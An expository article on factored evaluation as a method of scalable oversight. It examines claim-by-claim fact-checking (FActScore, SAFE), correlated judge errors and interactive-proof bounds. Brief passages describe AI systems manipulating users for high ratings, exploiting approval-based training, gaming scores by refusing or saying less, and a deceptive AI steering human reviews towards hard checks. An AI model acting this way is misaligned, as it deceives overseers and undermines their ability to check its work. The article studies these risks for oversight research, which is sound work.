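# Long-form fact-checking as a test of factored evaluation

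## Background: overseeing AI by checking its work in parts

In factored evaluation, someone splits a long piece of work into parts, separate checkers judge the parts, and a rule combines their verdicts into a verdict on the whole. AI safety researchers took it up in the late 2010s as a way for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is most widely used for a more modest purpose, measuring how much of an AI-written text is true. Researchers break the text into short factual statements, look each one up and count how many are true. Whether this practice is good evidence for using factored evaluation to supervise AI more broadly depends on how much other work resembles a list of facts.

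### The problem of scalable oversight

A machine-learning system learns a task from a training signal, which is a label, score or reward that separates good output from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for Go, because the rules determine who won. A person can supply it for labelling images or driving well, by demonstrating the task or judging the result. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". No single person can do them, or take in enough of the work to judge how well a machine has done it. The results may eventually become clear, but a system that must wait several years for economic growth figures learns very slowly.

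Developers who lack a good signal tend to use a substitute that correlates with what they want, which turns the lack of a good signal into a safety problem. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a fair guide to whether a product benefits people. But a system that maximises it may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

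Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models judge the work of AI systems whose output they could not reliably judge unaided. The term has been used for two problems, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a definition of each. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues prefer to call the second problem "amplified oversight", to distinguish it from the first.

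AI may well produce more work than people can review before it produces work too advanced for them to judge. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Yet Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight techniques among its research priorities but cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

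### From splitting the work to splitting the evaluation

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed a remedy called iterated amplification. A person divides a question that is too hard to answer alone into subquestions, gives these to several copies of the current AI system, and combines the results into an answer. For a proposed transit system, one copy might estimate the cost, another might work out how well the design serves particular groups of passengers, and the person would decide how to weigh the findings. The person and the copies together do somewhat better than one copy alone, so the system can train on their combined answers. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved system.

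This approach assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model so that they outperform a single copy. The paper's experiments did not test this assumption. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split the problems into parts. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

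Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to investigate that with human participants. It called the general idea factored cognition, which means solving a task by splitting it into small subtasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question in an unfamiliar field of physics, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. The question is how much such an organisation could work out if no member has time to learn the subject. The textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* says that a good split should produce parts that can be divided again until they are simple, that workers can complete without relying on one another, and whose results combine into a solution of the original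 problem.

Ought's first experiments split up the work of producing an answer. For example, participants asked for all the nouns in a sentence would divide the job among themselves and return a list. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the work of evaluation, with participants deciding which of two candidate answers to a question was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the switch. Where experts or trained AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding them from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Producing anything of interesting complexity from small pieces had also turned out to need enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, a method for telling better answers from worse can serve directly as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration doesn't measure how far an imperfect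 imitation falls short.

The new experiments deliberately limited the judge to reading 650 characters, too few for the whole music review that the question was about. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed rival answers, one honestly and the other under instructions to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' two replies in the same way. Quotations from the review were the only thing nobody could falsify. After some months, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for more than two months and 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict. One strategy that participants devised, called "Claim Validation", was to split each expert's answer into distinct claims and ask for evidence on each.

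### Claim-by-claim checking

That strategy closely resembles the procedure that language model researchers later made standard for factual texts. The best-known version is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures how much of a chatbot's biography of a real person is true. A single verdict on the whole text was too coarse, since nearly every text mixed truth and error. Sentences were also too coarse, because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues therefore chose as their unit the atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information (they call it an atomic fact).

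An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Clara Venn was a Danish chemist from Aarhus. She took her doctorate in Copenhagen in 1928. Her thesis was about purifying radium. It won her the Holm Medal in 1935." Suppose also that a trusted encyclopedia says her thesis was about wool dyes but confirms everything else.

The checker, human or machine, first splits the four sentences into atomic claims. Many of these make no sense alone ("It won her the Holm Medal"), so the checker rewrites each one so that it can be understood on its own. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls this decontextualisation and treats it as the complement of splitting, because it adds information to the pieces that splitting produces. The checker then searches for relevant passages and judges each claim against them.

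| Self-contained claim | Encyclopedia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn was Danish. | Danish | Supported |
| Clara Venn was a chemist. | Chemist | Supported |
| Clara Venn came from Aarhus. | Aarhus | Supported |
| Clara Venn took her doctorate in Copenhagen. | Copenhagen | Supported |
| Clara Venn took her doctorate in 1928. | 1928 | Supported |
| Clara Venn's doctoral thesis was about purifying radium. | Wool dyes | Not supported |
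| Clara Venn's doctoral thesis won her the Holm Medal. | Won for the thesis | Supported |
| Clara Venn received the Holm Medal in 1935. | 1935 | Supported |

The last step is to average. For a text y,

score(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in y),

which here is 7/8, or 87.5%. This share is the text's factual precision. To score a model, Min and colleagues average over all the biographies it agrees to write, leaving out refusals.

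Small choices in the procedure can change the score. If the rewriting step had replaced "It" with "Clara Venn's doctoral thesis on purifying radium", the seventh claim would also have failed and the score would have dropped to 75%. Min and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their data, where some claims became irrelevant because they depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. Omissions do not affect the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

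How to combine the verdicts is a separate choice. An average is additive, so one error among eight claims lowers the score by an eighth. Under a conjunctive rule, the whole text fails if any necessary part fails, so the biography of Clara Venn is wrong. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) came close to the conjunctive rule in checking summaries of academic papers. Its checker gives every claim a probability of being correct and multiplies the probabilities, "assuming independence" for simplicity. Eight claims at 0.95 each average 0.95, but their product is about 0.66.

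Min and colleagues first had freelancers check the claims, at $4 a biography, and then built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Later systems follow the same outline. Jain and colleagues' system, built at Google DeepMind, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and then rates the claims and the sentence.

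### Divided context and divided decisions

"Checking the parts separately" can describe two different arrangements. Under divided context, each checker sees only one part of the work. In Ought's later experiment with arguments about film reviews, for example, participants saw one step of an argument without the other steps (Ought, 2020). Under divided decisions, each checker sees the whole work but answers only a few of the questions about it. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) studied this arrangement in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They gave a model the complete submission every time and varied only how many criteria it judged at once.

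In the Clara Venn example, a checker under divided context receives only the seventh claim and the encyclopedia. It finds that her thesis did win the medal and passes the claim. A checker under divided decisions also has the four original sentences, so it can notice that the biography attributes the medal to radium work she never did.

Dividing the context and dividing the decisions also help with different weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues imagined a person overseeing something like a hundred-page design document, too large to take in, who could still look at small parts of it as needed. Only dividing the context helps that person. Dividing the decisions helps someone who can read everything but loses track when asked a hundred questions at once. Akinwande and colleagues found that reducing this overload improved agreement with experts on several kinds of professional work, but fact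 checks from *FActScore*, which they included as a control, lost no accuracy at any load they tried. Evidence that dividing the decisions works is therefore only weak evidence for dividing the context, which is what claim-by-claim checking usually does.

### Three tests of success, and two answers

Factored evaluation could "work" for factual texts in any of three senses, and a method can succeed in one sense but fail in another.

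Accuracy is how closely a checker's verdicts match the truth. Researchers measure it by comparing the verdicts with careful human labels, on single claims or on whole texts. A checker can do well on whole texts while misjudging many single claims, if it accepts about as many false claims as it rejects true ones, because these errors cancel out in the average.

The theory of scalable oversight depends on amplification, which means that a method helps a judge succeed where they would fail alone, even though they are weaker than the system they are judging. High accuracy does not establish amplification, because the checker may be as capable as the system it checks. Amplification can be tested with an experiment that Bowman and colleagues called sandwiching. The course summary *AGISF Week 4* describes it as having non-experts use the method to oversee a model that knows more than they do, after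 which experts check how well they did.

When a checker's verdicts are used as a training reward, the checker needs to be robust, because the system will learn to exploit whatever it lets through. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its plain average score by writing fewer facts or refusing more often. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so accuracy measured before training may be a poor guide to accuracy after it.

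One argument for counting fact-checking as a real success is that nobody designed the problem to be easy. Biographies written by chatbots in 2023 contained between 26 and 41 claims on average, some true and some false, and a reader asked whether a whole biography is accurate has no good way to begin. Once the biography is split into separate claims, a person with a search engine can often check each one, which is what Ought had hoped to achieve for harder questions. Jain and colleagues chose fact-checking for their oversight experiments because it is a pressing problem with deployed models and already difficult for human raters. George and Stuhlmüller, whose paper came out of Elicit, the research tool that Ought built, wrote that if similar methods extend to richer tasks, supervision could grow in step with the models.

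People who give the opposing answer focus on that "if". Min and colleagues say their score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well. Errors in a biography need not be independent of one another. Min and colleagues found more of them towards the end of a text, and they suggest this is partly because early mistakes lead to later ones. But checkers can usually use an encyclopedia to settle each claim without regard to the rest, so the dependence does little to distort the count.

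Research has no such encyclopedia to check claims against. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is safe. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low, but if all ten share one mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher, even though no checker found fault with any single paper. Some questions also still require judgement after the work is split up, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. They think existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine parts that are uncertain and correlated. They write that decomposition is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how far this holds for the hard-to-judge parts of alignment research.

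## Theory: when checking the parts amounts to checking the whole

Verdicts on the parts of a text add up to a sound verdict on the whole only if four conditions hold:

1. A checker can judge each part without seeing the others.
2. The parts together contain everything that matters.
3. Whoever combines the verdicts knows the right rule for doing so.
4. The checkers' errors do not line up, so a mistake by one checker is no sign that the others have made it too.

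All four assume that a competent person can reach a clear and correct verdict on each part. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight protocols rely on this assumption, and they expect it to fail for some parts of research, where experts disagree. The assumption is much safer for claims about birthplaces and prizes.

### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) asked when people can understand a complicated system by studying its parts. He answered that the system has to be nearly decomposable, which means that its elements interact strongly within a part and only weakly across parts.

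Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours each room has an even temperature but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

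Simon described the building with a table giving the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When the cubicles are grouped by room, the large numbers form square blocks and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero. A similar table for a text would give how much each passage should change a checker's verdict on another. Splitting the text is safe where the numbers linking the separated passages are small. This is true of most splits in a chatbot's biography of a chemist, but in a proof, step 40 may depend entirely on step 3.

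Another of Simon's examples shows how much a checker gains from judging parts separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, because the only feedback is whether the door opens, and that depends on all ten dials at once. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. A search result that confirms or refutes one claim is like a click.

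Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought the property was common in nature. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds a caution missing from his paper. In non-linear systems, a small difference in one place can have a large effect elsewhere, which makes it hard to separate the influence of connected parts. Arguments can behave this way too, since one wrong sign can overturn a conclusion.

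### Three meanings of "independent"

Both sides of the debate about fact-checking tend to talk about whether factual claims are "independent", but that word can mean three different things.

It can mean that a checker is able to judge one claim without the others. To confirm that Clara Venn, the invented chemist from the earlier example, came from Aarhus, a checker with an encyclopedia doesn't need to know anything about her thesis.

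Independence between claims can mean that finding one false claim is no reason to suspect the next. Chatbot biographies lack this property, as the build-up of errors towards the end of a text suggests. A chatbot that confuses Clara Venn with another chemist may get her birthplace, thesis and medal all wrong.

Finally, it can mean that the importance of one claim does not depend on whether another is true. Medical instructions are a counterexample. If a text names the wrong drug, a correct dose for that drug is no use to the patient.

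A text can have one of these properties without the others, and the rule for combining verdicts determines which of them a checker needs.

### Judging a claim without its context

Some claims change their meaning when taken out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence reporting that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A program may shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that he opposes regulating health care, and the checker would reject the claim even though the original sentence was accurate.

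To measure how often this happens, Metropolitansky and Larson took claims that four programs had extracted from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They wrote a second version of each claim with all the missing context restored, searched for evidence on each version separately and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the program and the search engine. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the extracted claim did not support the full version. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass because of a page about a Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

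GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fuller versions and gave the verdicts. Some verdicts might have changed even if it had checked the same wording twice, so missing context may account for less than 11.5% to 13.5%. Still, for most factual claims, a checker reaches the same verdict with or without the rest of the text.

### What the list of claims leaves out

Checking the parts separately cannot reveal a problem that lies outside the list of parts. The simplest case is content that the splitting step misses. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the most inclusive of the four programs captured 92% of the checkable information in a set of sentences, while the most selective captured 56%. The most inclusive program also turned about four-fifths of the uncheckable material, such as opinions, into claims. If the missed content differs in accuracy from the captured content, the average is biased.

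A list of claims can also leave out the relations between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built misleading summaries out of accurate statements. They had a model divide each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events, then shuffled the events and had the model write a fluent summary in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. In the reordered version, her evening with John appears to provoke the violence.

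*FActScore*, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, ranked the true summary above a reordered one 50.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole. That is better but still poor, so a model can miss a false order of events even when it reads the whole summary at once.

Something similar happens when a chatbot merges two people who share a name. Each claim is true of one of them, but the paragraph presents all the claims as facts about a single person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that *FActScore* overrates such paragraphs. When they used a version of the score that accounts for who each claim is about, the scores of four open models fell by more than 10%.

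Adding the missing relation to the list partly fixes both failures. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether events appear in the right order, and it beat earlier claim-based methods by more than 8%. This works when researchers know in advance which relations matter. A biography with 40 claims has 780 pairs, and a checker that considered every relation within every pair would lose much of the benefit of splitting the text into claims.

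### Averages and chains

Factual precision is by definition an average, so it meets the condition about the combining rule. But someone deciding whether to print a biography may care more about the worst error than about the average.

Averages are easy to estimate from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the share of supported claims in a random sample is likely to stray from the share in the whole text. For a sample of n claims and a gap of size t,

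P(|sample share − true share| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

With n = 100, the right-hand side equals 5% when t is about 0.136. Checking 100 randomly drawn claims therefore estimates a text's factual precision to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the text contains 500 claims or 50,000. The bound holds even if errors are not independent, for example if they are all in the last chapter, because the randomness comes from the sampling.

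Sampling works much less well for an argument in which every step is necessary, because such an argument needs a conjunctive verdict. If a 200-step argument contains one fatal flaw, a perfect checker who examines 20 random steps has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 190 steps for a 95% chance. An additive score would hide the flaw, since 199 sound steps out of 200 earn 99.5%. This is why oversight is so difficult for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can efficiently locate.

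The checker's mistakes also do more damage under a conjunctive rule. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and makes no other errors. On average this lowers an additive score by at most 2 points. But a sound 100-step argument passes only if the checker accepts all 100 steps, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Simon used the same arithmetic in a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each faces a 1% chance of interruption as he adds a part, and an interruption makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes about 44 attempts in a million. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, finishes nine in ten of them, and loses only the unfinished unit when he is interrupted. Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. A checker can do the equivalent of what Hora does by settling each step reliably,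 rechecking it if necessary, before relying on it in a verdict on the whole.

Philosophers call the gap between parts and whole the preface paradox, which Makinson (1965) described in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author has good reason to believe every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively distinguished between calling each belief rational and calling the whole set rational, since the example shows only that each belief is. In the same way, a checker can be right to accept each of 300 claims but wrong to certify that the book contains no errors.

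Makinson's later paper, *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, treats joining uncertain conclusions with "and" as a "lossy" step. How much certainty is lost depends on whether the claims go wrong independently. If they do, as George and Stuhlmüller assumed, eight claims that are each 95% likely to be true have a 66% chance of all being true. That chance rises to 95% if the claims are always wrong together, and falls to 60% if no two are ever wrong at once. With 300 claims at 99% each, it can be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

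Few arguments are plain chains. Some steps are asides, and some conclusions have two separate supports, so one can fail without harm. Researchers who check mathematical reasoning use a diagram called a premise graph to show which earlier steps each step relies on. For research evidence, the right rule for combining the parts can be unclear even when the parts are known because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, findings may share the same hidden mistake.

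### Checkers who make the same mistakes

Voting can repair much of the damage that checker errors do to a conjunctive verdict. Suppose three checkers examine every step and each wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly rejects a sound step with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

The effect on a sound 100-step argument is large, but it depends heavily on independence:

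| Checkers for each step | Chance that a sound 100-step argument passes |
|---|---|
| One checker | 13% |
| Three, with independent errors | 89% |
| Three, with errors correlated at 0.39 | 42% |
| Three, always making the same errors | 13% |

The row for partly correlated errors uses a simple model in which the three checkers act as a single checker on 39% of the steps and independently on the rest.

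Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can go under favourable conditions. They had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, with 20 disks. It takes just over a million moves, and a single wrong one counts as failure. They gave each move to a fresh model that saw only what it needed, and they kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. If each sample is correct with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the vote picks the correct move with probability

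1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, requiring a four-vote lead leaves about a 1% chance of any mistake in the million moves. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The method requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step. If a wrong answer is more likely, extra votes make it more certain to win. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted or otherwise suspicious answers to reduce errors that samples might share. Their models produced moves in a puzzle with known rules, which is a more favourable setting than judging someone else's work.

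Models used as judges share many more errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a fact-checker does with a passage and a claim. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people.

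The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation φ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, where independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel did no better than its best single member beyond a negligible 0.2 points.

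Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. By a rough estimate, panels of people had about twice as many effective votes. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, but even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.7 effective votes.

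A checker can also make the same errors as the system it checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the risk of an undetected error as the probability that the work is wrong times the probability that the checker accepts it when it is wrong. Using a different model as the checker helps only if it tends to err in different places, and the paper recommends measuring directly how much the two models' errors overlap.

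Fact-checking has an advantage here because an encyclopedia or a web page supplies information from outside the models. If a chatbot gets a thesis topic wrong, a checker that would make the same mistake from memory can still find the correct topic in the source. The advantage is smaller when the chatbot learned its mistake from that same source, or when it is hard to tell whether a passage supports the claim.

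### How reliable a human checker has to be

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out how reliable a person's individual checks must be to guarantee a verdict on the whole. They adapted interactive proofs, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In their version the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

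The main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI-written schedule contains any conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then picks requirements at random and checks each against fixed records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks pass in a row.

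The guarantee depends on three numbers:

- q is the most often that a correctly performed check can pass a false claim. With J requirements and at least one conflict, q is 1 − 1/J.
- c is the least often that the person performs a check correctly.
- a is the least often that an honest AI supplies an adequate answer.

If these stay the same throughout, a false claim survives n checks with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ, and a true claim survives with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Both bounds fall as n grows. A review must therefore be long enough to keep false acceptances within the tolerated rate, but short enough to do the same for false rejections. In one example, Zhang and colleagues set q at 20% and had c start at 98.5% and fall slightly with each check. Reviews of two to eleven checks kept false acceptances within 10% and false rejections within 20%, the rates they tolerated.

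For some tasks, no number of checks works. If a schedule has 100 requirements, the person performs 90% of checks correctly and false acceptance is limited to 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a perfect schedule passes that many is practically zero. By the same formulas, accepting a perfect schedule 90% of the time would require a person who makes no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks, even if the AI always answered adequately. Going through the full list once would take only 100 checks. The same holds for a text with 100 claims if the question is whether it contains any error.

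Random checks are far more effective when each one can detect an error anywhere in the whole. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying the product of two large matrices, with a 5% limit on false acceptance and a 10% limit on false rejection. Under their assumptions, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, and so might accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time. The person could instead run five quick tests, each of which multiplies both sides by a random vector. A wrong product passes each correctly performed test at most half the time, wherever the error lies. With the same total effort, the five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Looking up one claim in a biography, by contrast, reveals little about an error in another.

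The advantage of the smaller checks depends on assumed figures for mental effort. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed load of the full multiplication, the full multiplication also met both targets. Their proofs allow the checks to depend on one another, but require c to hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened before and however the AI presents its answers. A person's average success rate would not establish this, because a deceptive AI could steer the review towards the checks that people find hardest.

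Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a second model in place of the human, though it followed no prescribed checks. On difficult exam questions, one such verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted unchanged 32% of the other model's wrong initial answers but only 25% of the right ones. Nobody has yet measured the corresponding rates for people. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to compare one check of the whole with a series of smaller checks, giving reviewers the same claims, tools and total time.

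## Benchmark measurements: how accurate claim-by-claim checkers are and what the splitting adds

Zhang and colleagues had no measured error rates for human checkers to put into their formulas. Researchers have published such rates for automatic claim-by-claim checkers since 2023, but the rates alone don't show why a checker is accurate. A typical checker splits the text, searches for evidence and runs on a capable language model, and its accuracy could come from any of the three. The best way to find out how much the splitting adds is to turn it off and keep everything else the same.

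### Early checkers, 2023–2024

Min and colleagues reported that the automatic version of *FActScore* came within 2 percentage points of the scores from human checking. These scores are averages, which can hide mistakes on single claims. The method also takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on cheaper fact-checkers, reports that checking a biography of 110 to 150 words takes 130 to 205 separate comparisons between a claim and a document.

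George and Stuhlmüller tested verdicts on whole texts instead. They used HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle error. GPT-4, checking claim by claim, gave the right verdict on 76.2% of 4,000 test items. They also checked by hand about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on AI-written summaries of research abstracts. They agreed with every acceptance but with only 66% of the rejections, so they lowered their estimate of the average number of errors in a GPT-4 summary from 1.26 to 0.84. A known bias toward rejection is easy to correct in an average, but it does much more harm to a verdict on a whole text when one wrongly rejected claim is enough to fail the text.

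The best-known result comes from Google DeepMind's *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a checker called SAFE. It splits an answer into claims, runs Google searches on each one and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims from biographies written by chatbots. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

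Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman", which here meant better than crowd workers at checking claims in biographies with a search engine. If every shared verdict was correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims (the 72% on which the two agreed plus 76% of the remaining 28%) and the crowd workers on at most 79%. Any shared mistakes would lower both figures equally. The crowd workers were also not the best human checkers available, since someone had to judge who was right when they and SAFE disagreed.

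Wei and colleagues also changed the score, because factual precision alone does not penalise a text for saying very little. The user sets a number K of facts that a good answer should contain. Then

recall = (number of supported claims) ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1,

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Seven of the eight claims in the biography of Clara Venn are supported. For a reader who wants 14 facts, the biography's precision is 87.5%, its recall is 50% and its score is about 64%. This measure of recall only counts claims, so leaving out the most important fact lowers the score no more than leaving out a trivial one.

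### Measurements from 2026

If most claims in a set are true, a checker that accepts everything looks accurate. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

By this measure, even the newest checkers make many mistakes. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on sentences from AI-written answers, including biographies, replies to experts' questions and scientific texts. SAFE, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, averaged 53.5%. The paper's own system, running on the open model Qwen3-235B, had the best average, 70.4%.

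SAFE's 53.5% is compatible with its earlier success, because Wang and colleagues used different texts and made unsupported sentences count for half the score. They also converted SAFE's verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences, failing a sentence if any of its claims failed. Even so, the new figures show that plain accuracy can hide a checker's failure to catch unsupported sentences. In one test, a basic version of their own checker on GPT-4o mini was right about 79% of the sentences. It accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%.

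A more capable model did not reliably help. The full system averaged 65.2% with GPT-5.1 and 64.8% with GPT-4o mini, although with GPT-5.1 it reached a verdict on more sentences. None of the five models in the comparison was among the strongest when the paper appeared in August 2026, so current models may do better.

The splitting step seems to be a smaller source of error than the verdicts. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) measured how many names, dates and numbers survived when four models split compound sentences. The models kept about 94% or more in Wikipedia and social-media-style sentences, and 82% to 95% in news sentences. This measure would not detect a claim that kept every name, date and number but changed the meaning.

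Chatbots still get many facts wrong in biographies. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used *FActScore*'s procedure to grade five models' biographies of 500 people. Depending on the model, Wikipedia supported 65% to 79% of the claims but only 35% to 53% of the sentences.

Comparing accuracy at those two levels also gives a rough test of whether errors are independent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims and 46% of sentences were correct, and a sentence held about five claims on average. If errors were independent, a five-claim sentence would be fully correct only about 20% of the time. The comparison is inexact because sentences vary in length and the grading excluded opinions from the claims but not from the sentences. Still, a gap this wide suggests that errors cluster in the same sentences.

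### Splitting switched on and off

*MiniCheck* contains the cleanest comparison between checking sentences whole and checking them claim by claim. Its benchmark combines ten datasets of sentences, mostly AI-written, that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. In the first run, GPT-4 judged each sentence whole. In the second, a model split each sentence, usually into two to four atomic claims, and the sentence passed only if GPT-4 judged every claim to be supported. Splitting raised balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost of running the test set from $107 to $212. Among seven smaller checkers, it raised accuracy for four by up to 1.2 points and lowered it for three by up to 3.3 points.

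In the same experiment, adding any missing context to the sentences before checking them changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 75.3%. The model had already been given the right document, so it could usually guess who a pronoun such as "she" referred to. A checker that has to find its own evidence cannot rely on having the right document.

George and Stuhlmüller's results suggest that splitting helps weaker models more. They compared splitting with asking the model to reason step by step about the whole summary. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, but GPT-4's rose only from 75.5% to 76.2%, which could be chance. When ChatGPT listed all the claims and checked them in a single reply, its accuracy was 63.3%, so most of its gain came from checking the claims in separate calls. GPT-4's small gain fits Akinwande and colleagues' finding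 that fact checks do not overload a judge, since a model that can already handle several facts at once has little to gain from splitting.

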